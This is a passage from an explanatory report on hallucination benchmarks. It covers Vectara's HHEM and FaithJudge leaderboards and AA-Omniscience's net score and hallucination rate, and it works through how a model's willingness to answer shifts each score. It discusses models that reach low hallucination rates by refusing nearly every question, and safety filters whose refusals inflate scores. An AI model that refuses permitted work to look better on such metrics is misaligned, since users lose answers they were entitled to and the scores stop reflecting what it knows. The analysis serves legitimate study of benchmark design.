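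By majority label, 396 of the 750 summaries contained unwanted hallucinations, 84 contained benign ones, 67 contained questionable ones, and 203 were consistent with the article. HHEM-2.1-Open separated the unwanted cases from the consistent ones with a balanced accuracy of 52.6 percent, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers picked articles on which the detectors had disagreed, so HHEM probably does better on ordinary articles, and the share of unwanted hallucinations is a poor guide to how often models hallucinate in general.

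Annotators often disagreed about the benign and questionable cases, and Tamber and colleagues found that some labels were wrong. The ranking of the ten models also varied with the type of hallucination counted, even though people did all the labeling.

### FaithJudge, the second leaderboard

Tamber and colleagues used the FaithBench labels to build a better detector, FaithJudge, and a second Vectara leaderboard based on it. FaithJudge uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, to judge each new summary. The prompt includes other models' summaries of the same article, along with the passages people marked as hallucinated and the labels they chose.

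To test the method, the team gave FaithJudge nine of an article's ten labeled summaries and had it assess the tenth. It caught 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of 203 consistent summaries, for a balanced accuracy of 84 percent. Without the examples, o3-mini's best balanced accuracy was 68.8 percent. FaithJudge was unreliable on benign cases, flagging 34 of 84, and it tended to undercount hallucinations overall.

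FaithJudge's ranking of the ten FaithBench models was also closer to the human ranking than that of Vectara's main leaderboard. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order from the human labels, and the main leaderboard put 16. A random ranking would get about 22 wrong.

The FaithJudge leaderboard adds labeled material from RAGTruth, an earlier dataset, for a total of 511 items. Of these, 222 are articles to summarize, and in the rest the model answers questions from supplied passages or describes a business from structured data. The next table shows twelve models under HHEM in April 2025 and under FaithJudge. The middle column combines FaithJudge's two sets of summaries, so it is the closer match to HHEM's task.

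| Model | HHEM (%) | FaithJudge, summaries (%) | FaithJudge, all tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| o3-mini (high) | 0.8 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1 | 14.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2 | 18.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 19.8 | 15.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9 | 20.3 | 14.9 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 3.1 | 20.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0 | 20.3 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 22.5 | 16.0 |
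| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.6 | 25.7 | 20.5 |
| Phi-4 | 4.7 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 23.0 | 28.4 |

The two methods largely agree on the order of these models, and the same four have the lowest rates under both, but they disagree on the size of the differences. HHEM gives Llama 3.1 8B almost eight times the rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash, while FaithJudge gives it 1.6 times the rate on summaries. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, HHEM's rate falls from 1.9 to 1.5 to 1.2 percent, a drop of more than a third. FaithJudge shows hardly any trend, flagging 45, 44 and 42 of the same 222 summaries. Across all tasks, GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo, mainly because it made more mistakes with the business data.

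FaithJudge's rates are higher partly because its articles are harder. Besides the selection in FaithBench, the team dropped any RAGTruth source on which no earlier model had hallucinated. But difficulty can't explain the whole gap. HHEM's 0.8 percent rate for o3-mini means it flagged at most eight summaries of the 1,000 original articles, while FaithJudge flagged 25 of o3-mini's summaries on 72 articles from the same collection. The two tests may not have used identical summaries, and FaithJudge also counts unusable replies as hallucinations. Still, if two-thirds of those 25 are real errors, HHEM missed more of o3-mini's hallucinations than it caught.

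FaithJudge's rates depend heavily on which model acts as judge. For the same 511 replies by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini itself counted 31 hallucinations, o3-mini counted 52 and Llama 4 Maverick counted 71. None of the judges ranked itself first. Both o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick put Gemini first, Gemini put o3-mini ahead of itself by two replies, and all three put Llama 4 Maverick last. The method works only for articles that people have already annotated, so extending it to thousands of new ones is expensive.

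### Vectara's commercial interest

Vectara sells HHEM, the detector that produces its rankings. The company's paid platform uses HHEM to score replies, and Vectara's announcement of the rebuilt leaderboard ends by recommending HHEM and a companion product that corrects hallucinations. A leaderboard that shows leading models often hallucinating helps to sell both. In April 2025, one of Vectara's models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fourth with a hallucination rate of 0.9 percent.

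None of this shows that Vectara has skewed the results. Its researchers published much of the evidence against HHEM. They also built FaithJudge as a remedy, even though Vectara had earlier criticized using language models as judges, warning that a model update could reverse their ratings.

More seriously, outsiders can't repeat the current test. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* describes the leaderboard's detector as the commercial version, and DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's profile of the project, identified it in May 2026 as HHEM-2.3. Tamber and colleagues' accuracy figures are for the open versions of HHEM-1.0 and HHEM-2.1. The commercial detector may well be more accurate, but those figures can't show by how much, or how well it works on articles of 32,000 tokens.

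## Knowledge scores that subtract wrong answers: AA-Omniscience

Unlike Vectara's test, AA-Omniscience gives a model only a question, without the facts needed to answer it. Like SimpleQA, it tests parametric knowledge, but its headline figure is the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis released the test in November 2025, arguing that most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance and so encourage developers to train models that guess.

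### Writing the questions

The original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics combined. The team chose fields where people increasingly use language models and where work depends on precise facts. These fields account for 44 percent of US wages. The questions are more specialized than SimpleQA's. One example in the paper asks which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 court case, and another asks which version of NumPy, a programming library, first accepted an empty list for a particular setting.

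The GPT-5 agent dealt with unclear questions and removed questions that were too similar to each other or too easy. It also tried to make sure that the questions tested knowledge of a subject rather than of a particular web page. One draft asked what error occurs "in the example of super.prop", which makes sense only to someone with the page open. The agent rewrote it to ask which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

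People reviewed the results, but Jackson and colleagues, unlike OpenAI with SimpleQA, did not publish an estimate of how many questions are faulty. Artificial Analysis later corrected several that were ambiguous or contained errors.

To keep the test difficult, the team tried each question on models from many leading developers. The final set of questions therefore depended partly on how the models of 2025 answered them, which is the same kind of selection effect as in SimpleQA. The effect on any one developer's models should be smaller here, because the team didn't rely on a single company's models.

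The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly, but it doesn't give the size of the penalty. The rule that a model should answer whenever its confidence is above 50 percent therefore can't be inferred from the prompt. A model that abstains below 80 percent confidence is following the instructions reasonably, but it loses points it could have won.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are all in English and that many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. A new model generation could therefore become much better or worse at Indonesian tax law, for example, without any visible change in its score.

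The other weakness is that GPT-5 wrote the questions, and its wording may suit OpenAI's own models. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at launch, but that could simply reflect what it knows. Checking for an advantage would require a second set of questions written by another developer's model, and the team suggests using several models in future. Any such advantage matters most when comparing OpenAI's models with other companies' models, and less when comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, which probably share it.

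The team also favored recent facts, which disadvantages models with older training data. They consider the effect minimal because fewer than 2 percent of the questions have answers that first became public in 2025. That is reassuring for comparisons among recent models, but a model whose training data ends in 2023 is also at a disadvantage on facts from 2024, so part of its successor's gain may come from newer data alone.

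### The launch results

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The table shows two of these three and two lower-scoring models. The wrong-answer shares and the net scores marked "about" were calculated from the rounded percentages in the paper.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong-answer share (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
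| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 48 | 31 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 81 | 49 | about −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got fewer than half as many questions right as GPT-5 and would be far behind it on accuracy alone, but it ranked higher on AA-Omniscience.

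As with SimpleQA, these low scores apply only to questions that the team had selected to be difficult.

No model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 ranked first in business; and Grok 4 ranked first in both health and science. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science but sixteenth overall. The overall net score can therefore rise from one generation to the next while the score in a particular user's field falls.

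General ability was also a poor guide to net score. MiniMax-M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis' composite index of other tests but had poor net scores because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, though both were more capable in general.

### Larger models know more but don't abstain more

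Jackson and colleagues compared models by number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. They could do this only for open models, whose sizes are public. Larger models got more questions right, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 on net score largely because its hallucination rate was only 51 percent. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also outscored some larger models.

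Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, released after the paper, show the pattern within one family. The figures below come from Jackson and colleagues' live results as of March 2026. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Where a model has two entries, the table uses the one with the higher accuracy. The net scores can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
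|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 1 | 37 | −35 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 13 | 80 | −57 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15 | 82 | −56 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 21 | 80 | −42 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 25 | 85 | −40 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 31 | 89 | −30 |

Accuracy rises with each increase in model size. The hallucination rate also rises, from 37 percent for the smallest model to 89 percent for the largest, although it barely changes in the middle of the range. In this family, the bigger models were more likely to give a wrong answer when they didn't have the right one. The paper's broader comparison doesn't show that size causes this, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that design and training matter more.

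In the table, the 0.8B model has a higher net score than the 122B model because it gives far fewer wrong answers. It gets only about 1 question in 100 right, compared with 25 for the 122B model, so few people would choose it as a source of facts.

### The size of the penalty

A model that refused every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a limitation but note that no model came close to refusing every question. The lowest answer rate was 42 percent, and the next lowest was 65 percent.

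A model that refuses every question gets a net score of zero, which beats fewer models as they improve. In the March 2026 results, about 16 of more than 200 entries had a net score above zero, so a model that always refused would still have ranked around seventeenth, ahead of more than 90 percent of the entries.

The half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest for a future version would raise scores and change some rankings. With the launch figures, GPT-5 would rise from about −10 to about 14 and overtake Claude 4.5 Haiku, which would rise from about −6 to about 5. A penalty larger than 1 would widen Haiku's original lead.

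Artificial Analysis doesn't use the net score in its composite index. Under its methodology, accuracy makes up 10 percent of the index and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5 percent. This gives more weight to knowledge, but a model that refused every question would still earn all 5 points for not hallucinating, despite earning none for accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro, with its March figures of 56 percent accuracy and a 91 percent hallucination rate, would earn only about 6 points in total.

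### Version 1.1

Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 in October 2026, with 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics as the original set. The company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published with the original test, added new questions, and corrected others. It says that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

The new set arrived with version 5.0 of the composite index, apparently in the last week of the month. Sebastian Raschka (2026), a researcher who keeps an online gallery of language models, saved the old index totals as of October 24 and added the new ones on November 1. He stores them in separate fields and records no new score for a model if Artificial Analysis hasn't published one. This is a sensible way to handle a version break because it prevents anyone from accidentally plotting both sets of figures as one trend.

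Removing easy questions can sharply lower a model's net score without changing its hallucination rate. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67 percent and a net score of 43 on the old set, so it answered about 24 percent of the questions incorrectly. That is roughly 4,020 right and 1,440 wrong out of 6,000. If Artificial Analysis had removed 2,000 questions that the model got right and changed nothing else, the model would have 2,020 right and 1,440 wrong out of 4,000. Its accuracy would fall to about 51 percent and its net score to 14.5. Its hallucination rate would stay at about 73 percent, because that formula excludes the questions a model gets right.

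The real revision also added and corrected questions, which can change the hallucination rate too. A weaker model may also have missed some of the questions that stronger ones found easy. For the leading models, the revision probably affected the hallucination rate least of the three measures, but it still isn't safe to join their rates from the two versions into one series.

### The leaders since launch

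The next table gives the best result on each measure at five dates. The April figures come from Jackson and colleagues' live results page, the September figures from the same page at a later date, and the early December figures from Artificial Analysis's page for version 1.1.

| Date | Version | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
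| March 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | Gemini 3 Pro, 56% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 25% |
| April 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| December 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

The best net score rose by about 39 points in the ten months of version 1. Artificial Analysis changed the grader twice in that time, but those changes are very unlikely to explain so large a rise. The leading models of 2025 gave about as many right answers as wrong ones, while those of September 2026 gave far more right answers than wrong ones on the same questions.

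Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on the new questions, 24 points higher than Fable 5.1 scored on the old ones. The exact difference is meaningless because the scores come from different versions of the test. But most models lost points in the move to version 1.1, so the new questions probably don't explain the gain.

The hallucination-rate column is a poor record of progress because a model can do well on it by abstaining. MiniCPM5-1B led in September with a rate of 1 percent, but it is a tiny model, and models of about its size got only about 4 to 7 percent of the questions right in the March results. A model that knows so little can reach 1 percent only by abstaining on nearly every question. If it got 5 percent of the questions right, its net score would be about 4, close to the score that led the whole board at launch. Another small model, LFM3-1.7B, ranked third in December with a hallucination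 rate of 8 percent.

The two Gemini 4 models at the top in December are a different case, because they come from a leading developer. Neither is among the top three on net score, where third place stands at 64, so with a hallucination rate of 4 percent, their accuracy can be at most about 66 percent. They may know a lot, but they must know less of this material than Fable 5.2, or at least answer less of it.

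Fable 5.2 leads on two measures without being especially cautious. Its accuracy is 79 percent and its net score is 67, so it gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Those 12 are out of the 21 questions it didn't get right, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 57 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon can't have given more than about 4 or 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy.

Whether Carbon or Fable 5.2 is more reliable again depends on the penalty. If Carbon got 60 questions in 100 right and fewer than 2 wrong, Fable 5.2 would score higher at a penalty of 1, but Carbon would score higher at any penalty above about 1.8. The effect of a model's willingness to answer on each score needs separate treatment, because willingness can change between generations even when knowledge doesn't.

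### A false zero on the live page

Live tables can also contain plain errors. In March 2026, the highlights on the results page listed Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus with hallucination rates of 0 percent, ahead of Claude 4.5 Haiku at 25 percent. Jackson and colleagues' launch announcement had put Claude 4.1 Opus at 48 percent. The table above leaves out both 0 percent figures.

The other figures on the page show that the zero can't be right. A model with a hallucination rate of 0 percent gives no wrong answers, so its net score equals its accuracy. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36 percent at launch, so with no wrong answers it would have scored 36 and ranked first. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was first in the same highlights, with 33. Neither Opus model had a row in the data behind the charts, so the software probably treated a missing value as zero. By April, both Opus models had disappeared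 from the highlights.

The launch announcement gives Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate as 28 percent in one place and 26 percent in another. The paper gives it as 26 percent.

A two-point difference would rarely mislead anyone, but the false zero could. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60 percent in the March data, so a reader who trusted the highlights would have concluded that Anthropic's Opus models went from never hallucinating to hallucinating most of the time they lacked an answer. With the launch figure in place of the zero, the rate rose from 48 to 60 percent, while the net score improved from about 5 to 13.

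## How often models answer, and what that does to each score

Whether a model answers a hard question depends on its knowledge and its confidence threshold for answering. A developer can raise the threshold without changing the model's knowledge, for instance by training it to respond "I don't know" more readily. The threshold can also fall, as with the chatbots that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found declining fewer questions over time.

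Suppose the invented model used earlier to explain the formulas would get 45 right, 5 partially right and 50 wrong if it had to answer all 100 questions. The table shows its scores at three answer rates, with the earlier results in the middle.

| | Answers only when fairly sure | Answers most questions | Answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 | 40 | 45 |
| Partially right | 5 | 5 | 5 |
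| Wrong | 21 | 35 | 50 |
| Abstained | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| F-score | 42.5 | 44.4 | 45.0 |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | 32% | 58% | 91% |
| Net score | 13 | 5 | −5 |

The model's knowledge is the same in all three columns. The version that answers everything does best on accuracy and the F-score, while the most cautious version does best on the net score and the hallucination rate.

The hallucination rate rises whenever a right or wrong answer replaces an abstention. A wrong answer adds to the numerator. A right answer takes a question out of the denominator, so a model that learns a fact it used to abstain on gets a slightly worse rate. In the middle column, one more right answer would change 35/60 into 35/59.

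### Two identities

Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy, net score and hallucination rate for AA-Omniscience, but its results page has no chart of the wrong-answer share. Simple algebra recovers it. The net score is 100 times the difference between accuracy and the wrong-answer share, so

wrong-answer share = accuracy − net score / 100.

The responses that were not correct make up 1 minus accuracy of all questions, and the hallucination rate is the wrong part of them:

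hallucination rate = wrong-answer share / (1 − accuracy).

Both identities still hold when some answers are partial. A partial answer counts as zero in the net score and is included among the responses that were not correct. Subtracting the right and wrong answers from the total leaves partial answers and abstentions combined.

Artificial Analysis (2026) published nearly all of its figures for MiniCPM5-2B, a small model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, so we can use them to check the calculation. The model had an accuracy of 8 percent and a net score of −12, so it answered 20 percent of the questions wrong. That gives a hallucination rate of 20/92, or 22 percent, which matches the published rate. The model attempted 29 percent of the questions, so about 1 percent must have been partial answers.

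Rounding makes the values derived from these identities less precise. If accuracy and net score are both rounded to whole numbers, the derived wrong-answer share can be off by up to one percentage point. The error in the hallucination rate is larger, and it grows as accuracy rises, because the same point is divided by a smaller number of misses. For Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' current board, the rounded figures are consistent with a wrong-answer share of 11 to 13 percent and a hallucination rate of 51 to 63 percent.

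### Equal accuracy, different willingness

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were both 39 percent accurate in Jackson and colleagues' paper, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81 percent and Grok 4's was 64 percent, so GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions.

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues' results page listed accuracy and hallucination rate to many decimal places, and multiplying them out gives whole numbers of questions. All the counts below and the first two net scores are derived from these figures. The published net scores of the two Gemini models, 16 and 33, match those calculated from the counts.

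| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2,439 | 2,924 | 637 | 82 | −8 |
| Grok 4 | 2,483 | 2,258 | 1,259 | 64 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3,354 | 2,406 | 240 | 91 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,315 | 1,339 | 1,346 | 50 | 33 |

When two models have nearly the same accuracy, the wrong-answer share, the hallucination rate and the net score all rank them the same way. Here all three are better for Grok 4, which gave 666 fewer wrong answers.

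Grok 4 may also have slightly more factual knowledge than GPT-5. It got 44 more questions right, although GPT-5 gave 622 more answers that were either right or wrong. If Grok 4 had guessed on another 622 questions and got only a tenth of them right, its accuracy would have been about one percentage point higher.

The net score rose by 17 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the newer model gave 39 fewer right answers. The gain came from 1,067 fewer wrong answers, while partial answers and abstentions rose from 240 to 1,346. Artificial Analysis (2026) likewise described the release as a major improvement in the tendency to guess wrongly.

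It put the fall in the hallucination rate at 38 percentage points, but the March figures give 41. The difference comes from the older model, whose rate was 88 percent at launch and 91 percent by March. That model's net score also rose, from the 13 reported in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* to 16.

More abstention is an improvement only if the model abstains on questions it would have gotten wrong. Of Gemini 3 Pro's answers that were graded either right or wrong, 58 percent were right. If its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had declined to answer 1,106 of those questions at random, its total of right answers would have fallen by about 640, but it fell by only 39. Either Gemini 3.1 Pro is good at identifying which of its answers would be wrong, or it also learned new facts that made up for right answers it withheld. Both would be improvements, but we can't tell from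 the totals how much each contributed.

### Fewer wrong answers and a higher hallucination rate

Accuracy was nearly equal in those two comparisons. When accuracy changes a lot, the hallucination rate and the wrong-answer share can move in opposite directions. This happened between two models tested on version 1: Claude 4.1 Opus, which led the board at launch, and Claude Fable 5, which led it in August 2026. The table gives figures per 100 questions, calculated from the rounded accuracy and net score.

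| Model | Right | Wrong (derived) | Partial or abstained (derived) | Hallucination rate (derived, %) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 63 | 43 |

The published hallucination rates are close to the derived ones. Jackson and colleagues' launch announcement reported 48 percent for Claude 4.1 Opus, and Artificial Analysis (2026) later reported 63.6 percent for Fable 5.

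Fable 5 gave about 9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, yet its hallucination rate is about 14 points higher. Its wrong answers fell by roughly 30 percent, but the questions it did not answer correctly fell by about 45 percent, from 64 to 35. The rate rises whenever the first number falls by a smaller percentage than the second. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100 percent.

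Fable 5 may be more likely to make up an answer when it lacks the correct one, but the figures don't establish this. Claude 4.1 Opus's rate covers the 64 questions it missed, while Fable 5's covers the 35 that remained after a large gain in knowledge.

Suppose Fable 5 learned the answers to 29 questions that Opus had missed, 9 of which Opus had answered wrongly and 20 of which it had answered partially or abstained from, and treated the remaining 35 exactly as Opus had. Fable 5 would then have 22 wrong answers, compared with Opus's 31, and 13 partial answers and abstentions, compared with Opus's 33. These are Fable 5's actual figures. The hallucination rate would have risen from 49 to 63 percent without any change in how the model handled questions it couldn't answer.

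The same totals also fit an explanation less favorable to Fable 5. If the 29 questions were a representative sample of the ones Opus had missed, Opus would have answered about 17 of the remaining 35 wrongly. Fable 5's 22 wrong answers would then mean that it guesses more often on the same material.

The remaining questions will probably produce more wrong answers. A cautious model tends to abstain on facts it has learned only weakly, and a larger successor may well have learned many of them better. Errors on questions with a popular but wrong answer are harder to eliminate, since a model may be confident in that answer. Questions with a faulty reference answer also make up a growing share of the misses, as on SimpleQA Verified. Nobody has measured the size of these effects for this pair.

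A direct test would compare the two models only on questions that both missed. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish results question by question, but it released 600 of the version 1 questions, chosen to match the full set. Anyone with access to both models could test them on these questions. Fable 5 would miss about 210, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about 7 points and to show whether Opus handled the same questions very differently.

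The size of the rise is also uncertain. When Fable 5 came out in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its net score as 40, and The Decoder gave its hallucination rate as 55 percent. These imply an accuracy of about 61 percent and a wrong-answer share of about 21 percent. By the end of August, its hallucination rate was almost 9 points higher, though its wrong-answer share had barely moved. Artificial Analysis had revised its grading since June, which may explain the difference. The figures for Claude 4.1 Opus predate that revision, so the June figures are probably the fairer comparison. On those figures, Fable 5 still has a lower wrong-answer share and a higher hallucination rate than Opus.

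A model's hallucination rate can rise because it guesses more often or because the set of questions it misses has changed. News reports often assume more guessing. The Decoder wrote that Claude Opus 5's rate climbed to 50 percent because the model responds more often when it is uncertain. That may be right, but checking it requires a separate measure of how often the model answers.

### A model that hardly answers

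MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only one billion parameters, led the board in August and September 2026 with a hallucination rate of 1 percent. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gives its net score as −1 and reports that it declined the vast majority of the questions.

A net score of −1 means that the model's share of wrong answers was one percentage point higher than its accuracy. A hallucination rate of 1 percent means that it gave wrong answers to 1 percent of the questions it didn't get right. If both figures are exact, its accuracy was zero and it answered one question in 100.

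Because of rounding, the model's net score could have been as high as −0.5 and its hallucination rate as high as 1.5 percent. It would then have gotten about 1 percent of the 6,000 questions right and 1.5 percent wrong, or roughly 60 and 90 questions. So its answer rate was at most about 2.5 percent, not counting any partial answers. This assumes that its net score from May still applied when the 1 percent hallucination rate appeared on the board in August.

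The simplest way to lower a hallucination rate is to refuse every question, and MiniCPM5-1B came close to doing that. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate and a net score of zero. It would beat MiniCPM5-1B on both measures, because the few answers MiniCPM5-1B gave lowered its net score by a point.

Other very small models guess freely and score far lower. Qwen3.5 0.8B, run without reasoning, had a net score of −89. Right and wrong answers can't add up to more than 100 percent, so it got at most about 6 percent of the questions right. Its net score is 88 points below MiniCPM5-1B's, but the two differ in accuracy by at most 6 points, so nearly all of the gap comes from how often each model answers.

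A visitor to MiniCPM5-1B's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, asked whether the model's better hallucination rate than models such as Opus 5 was a mistake. OpenBMB replied that many of the questions are too hard for a model this small, that frequent refusals can produce such a result, and that the hallucination rate has to be read together with answer rate and accuracy. For that reason, it had left the rate out of its own description of the model.

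OpenBMB's next and larger model, MiniCPM5-2B, clearly gave more right answers than the 1B model, as accuracy rose from at most 1 percent to 8 percent. But its headline figures were worse. The hallucination rate rose from 1 to 22 percent, and the net score fell from −1 to −12. The comparison isn't clean, because the 2B model reasons before it replies and these results for the 1B model come from a version that doesn't.

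A low hallucination rate also doesn't mean that a model's answers are usually right. MiniCPM5-2B answered about 29 questions in 100 and got about 20 wrong, or 69 percent of its answers. Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 93 in 100 and got about 24 wrong, or roughly 25 percent of its answers. Yet its hallucination rate was 73 percent, more than three times MiniCPM5-2B's.

### Refusals for reasons other than ignorance

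Under the grader's instructions in Jackson and colleagues' paper, a reply counts as "not attempted" if it admits ignorance, refuses to answer for any other reason, or is empty. Declining a biology question because of a safety rule therefore gets the same credit as admitting ignorance.

This can lower the hallucination rate considerably. Suppose a model gets 65 questions in 100 right and 22 wrong, and its developer adds a safety filter that blocks 8 percent of the questions, regardless of whether the model would answer them correctly. The model would then get about 60 right and 20 wrong. Its hallucination rate would drop from 63 to 50 percent, mainly because five questions it could answer correctly would now count among its misses. Its net score would fall by about three points.

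When a safety system flags a message, Anthropic's Fable 5 can pass it to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Artificial Analysis, this happened in about 8 percent of the tasks in its composite index, mostly on scientific questions from tests that included AA-Omniscience. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Artificial Analysis counted the replacement answers, so the published scores combine results from two models. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores with the replacement answers and a second that treated every refusal as a failure. The second approach removes any reward for refusing, but it also penalizes admissions of ignorance, so it would suit a test of completed work better than a test of hallucination.

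### Refusals in summarization

AA-Omniscience keeps abstentions in the denominator, which lowers the share of wrong answers. Vectara leaves refusals out, so refusing lowers the hallucination rate only if the model refuses articles it would have summarized badly. A model that summarized one easy article faithfully and refused the rest would have a rate of zero.

The 95 percent cut-off that Vectara applied to its chart of the best models rules out such extreme cases, but refusals can still lower a model's published rate. Suppose a model would hallucinate in 10 percent of its summaries if it summarized every article, but it refuses 5 percent of them. If it would have hallucinated on all the articles it refused, its published rate would be 5/95, or 5.3 percent, about half of what it should be. Such a complete overlap is unlikely. If the refused articles were twice as likely as the average article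 to cause a hallucination, the published rate would be 9.5 percent.

A reader can also use the answer rate to set limits on the effect of refusals. A model with a 5 percent hallucination rate and a 95 percent answer rate produced unsupported summaries for 4.75 percent of all articles. If it had answered every article it refused, and all of those summaries had been unsupported, the figure would be 9.75 percent. If the difference between two generations is larger than these limits allow, refusals alone can't explain it.

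Vectara's earlier method avoided this problem by scoring every model on the same 831 articles. But a refusal by any one model removed an article from every model's score, and the 169 missing articles were probably harder than average.

Refusing to summarize an article is harder to justify than abstaining on a factual question, because the article normally supplies the facts. Vectara's prompt does ask models to refuse when a text is unreadable or insufficient, but the answer rate doesn't separate these justified refusals from the rest.

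### Telling more knowledge from more caution

To tell whether a new generation knows more or is just more cautious, readers need the numbers of right, wrong and partial answers and abstentions for both models on the same questions. On AA-Omniscience, they can work out the numbers of right and wrong answers from accuracy and the net score. To separate partial answers from abstentions, they also need the answer rate, which Artificial Analysis reports only for some models.

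These counts show how much of a change could come from a greater willingness to answer. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5, right answers rose by 29 per 100 questions, while partial answers and abstentions fell by 20. Even if Fable 5 had guessed on 20 more questions and got them all right, that would explain only 20 of the 29 added right answers. Guesses are usually right much less often. If a quarter of these were right, willingness would account for 5 of the 29, and most of the rest would have to come from knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro's number of right answers hardly changed, so its totals are evidence of better-placed caution but not of greater knowledge.

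The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis reported that accuracy rose from 65.4 to 67.2 percent and the hallucination rate from 63.6 to 72.6 percent, and that the two changes canceled out in the net score. That is 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones per 1,000 questions. Fable 5.1 may have learned a little more, or it may have had the same knowledge and guessed more often, with half of the extra guesses turning out right. Its record accuracy fits either explanation. A penalty of 2 points per wrong answer would have put Fable 5.1 nearly 2 points behind Fable 5, while a penalty of half a point would have put it about 1 point ahead.

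Running each model twice would largely settle such cases. In one run, the prompt would tell the model to guess whenever it was unsure, as Epoch AI now does on SimpleQA Verified, so accuracy would mostly reflect knowledge. In the other, the prompt would let the model decline to answer, and the tester would count how many of the declined questions it had got wrong in the first run and how many it had got right. If Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had the same accuracy when told to guess, the 18 extra right answers would come from answering more often.

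## Changed prompts, settings, question sets and graders

Telling a model to guess or to admit ignorance can change its scores a lot, as Epoch AI's instruction to guess did on SimpleQA Verified. A new reasoning setting, question set or grader can also create an apparent trend between generations.

### Instructions to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice, with one right option and three wrong ones, and gave models the same questions under two prompts. The first prompt required an answer. In the second, they added a fifth option for abstaining, warned that some questions might have no correct answer (although all of them did), and advised that "it's better to be safe than sorry".

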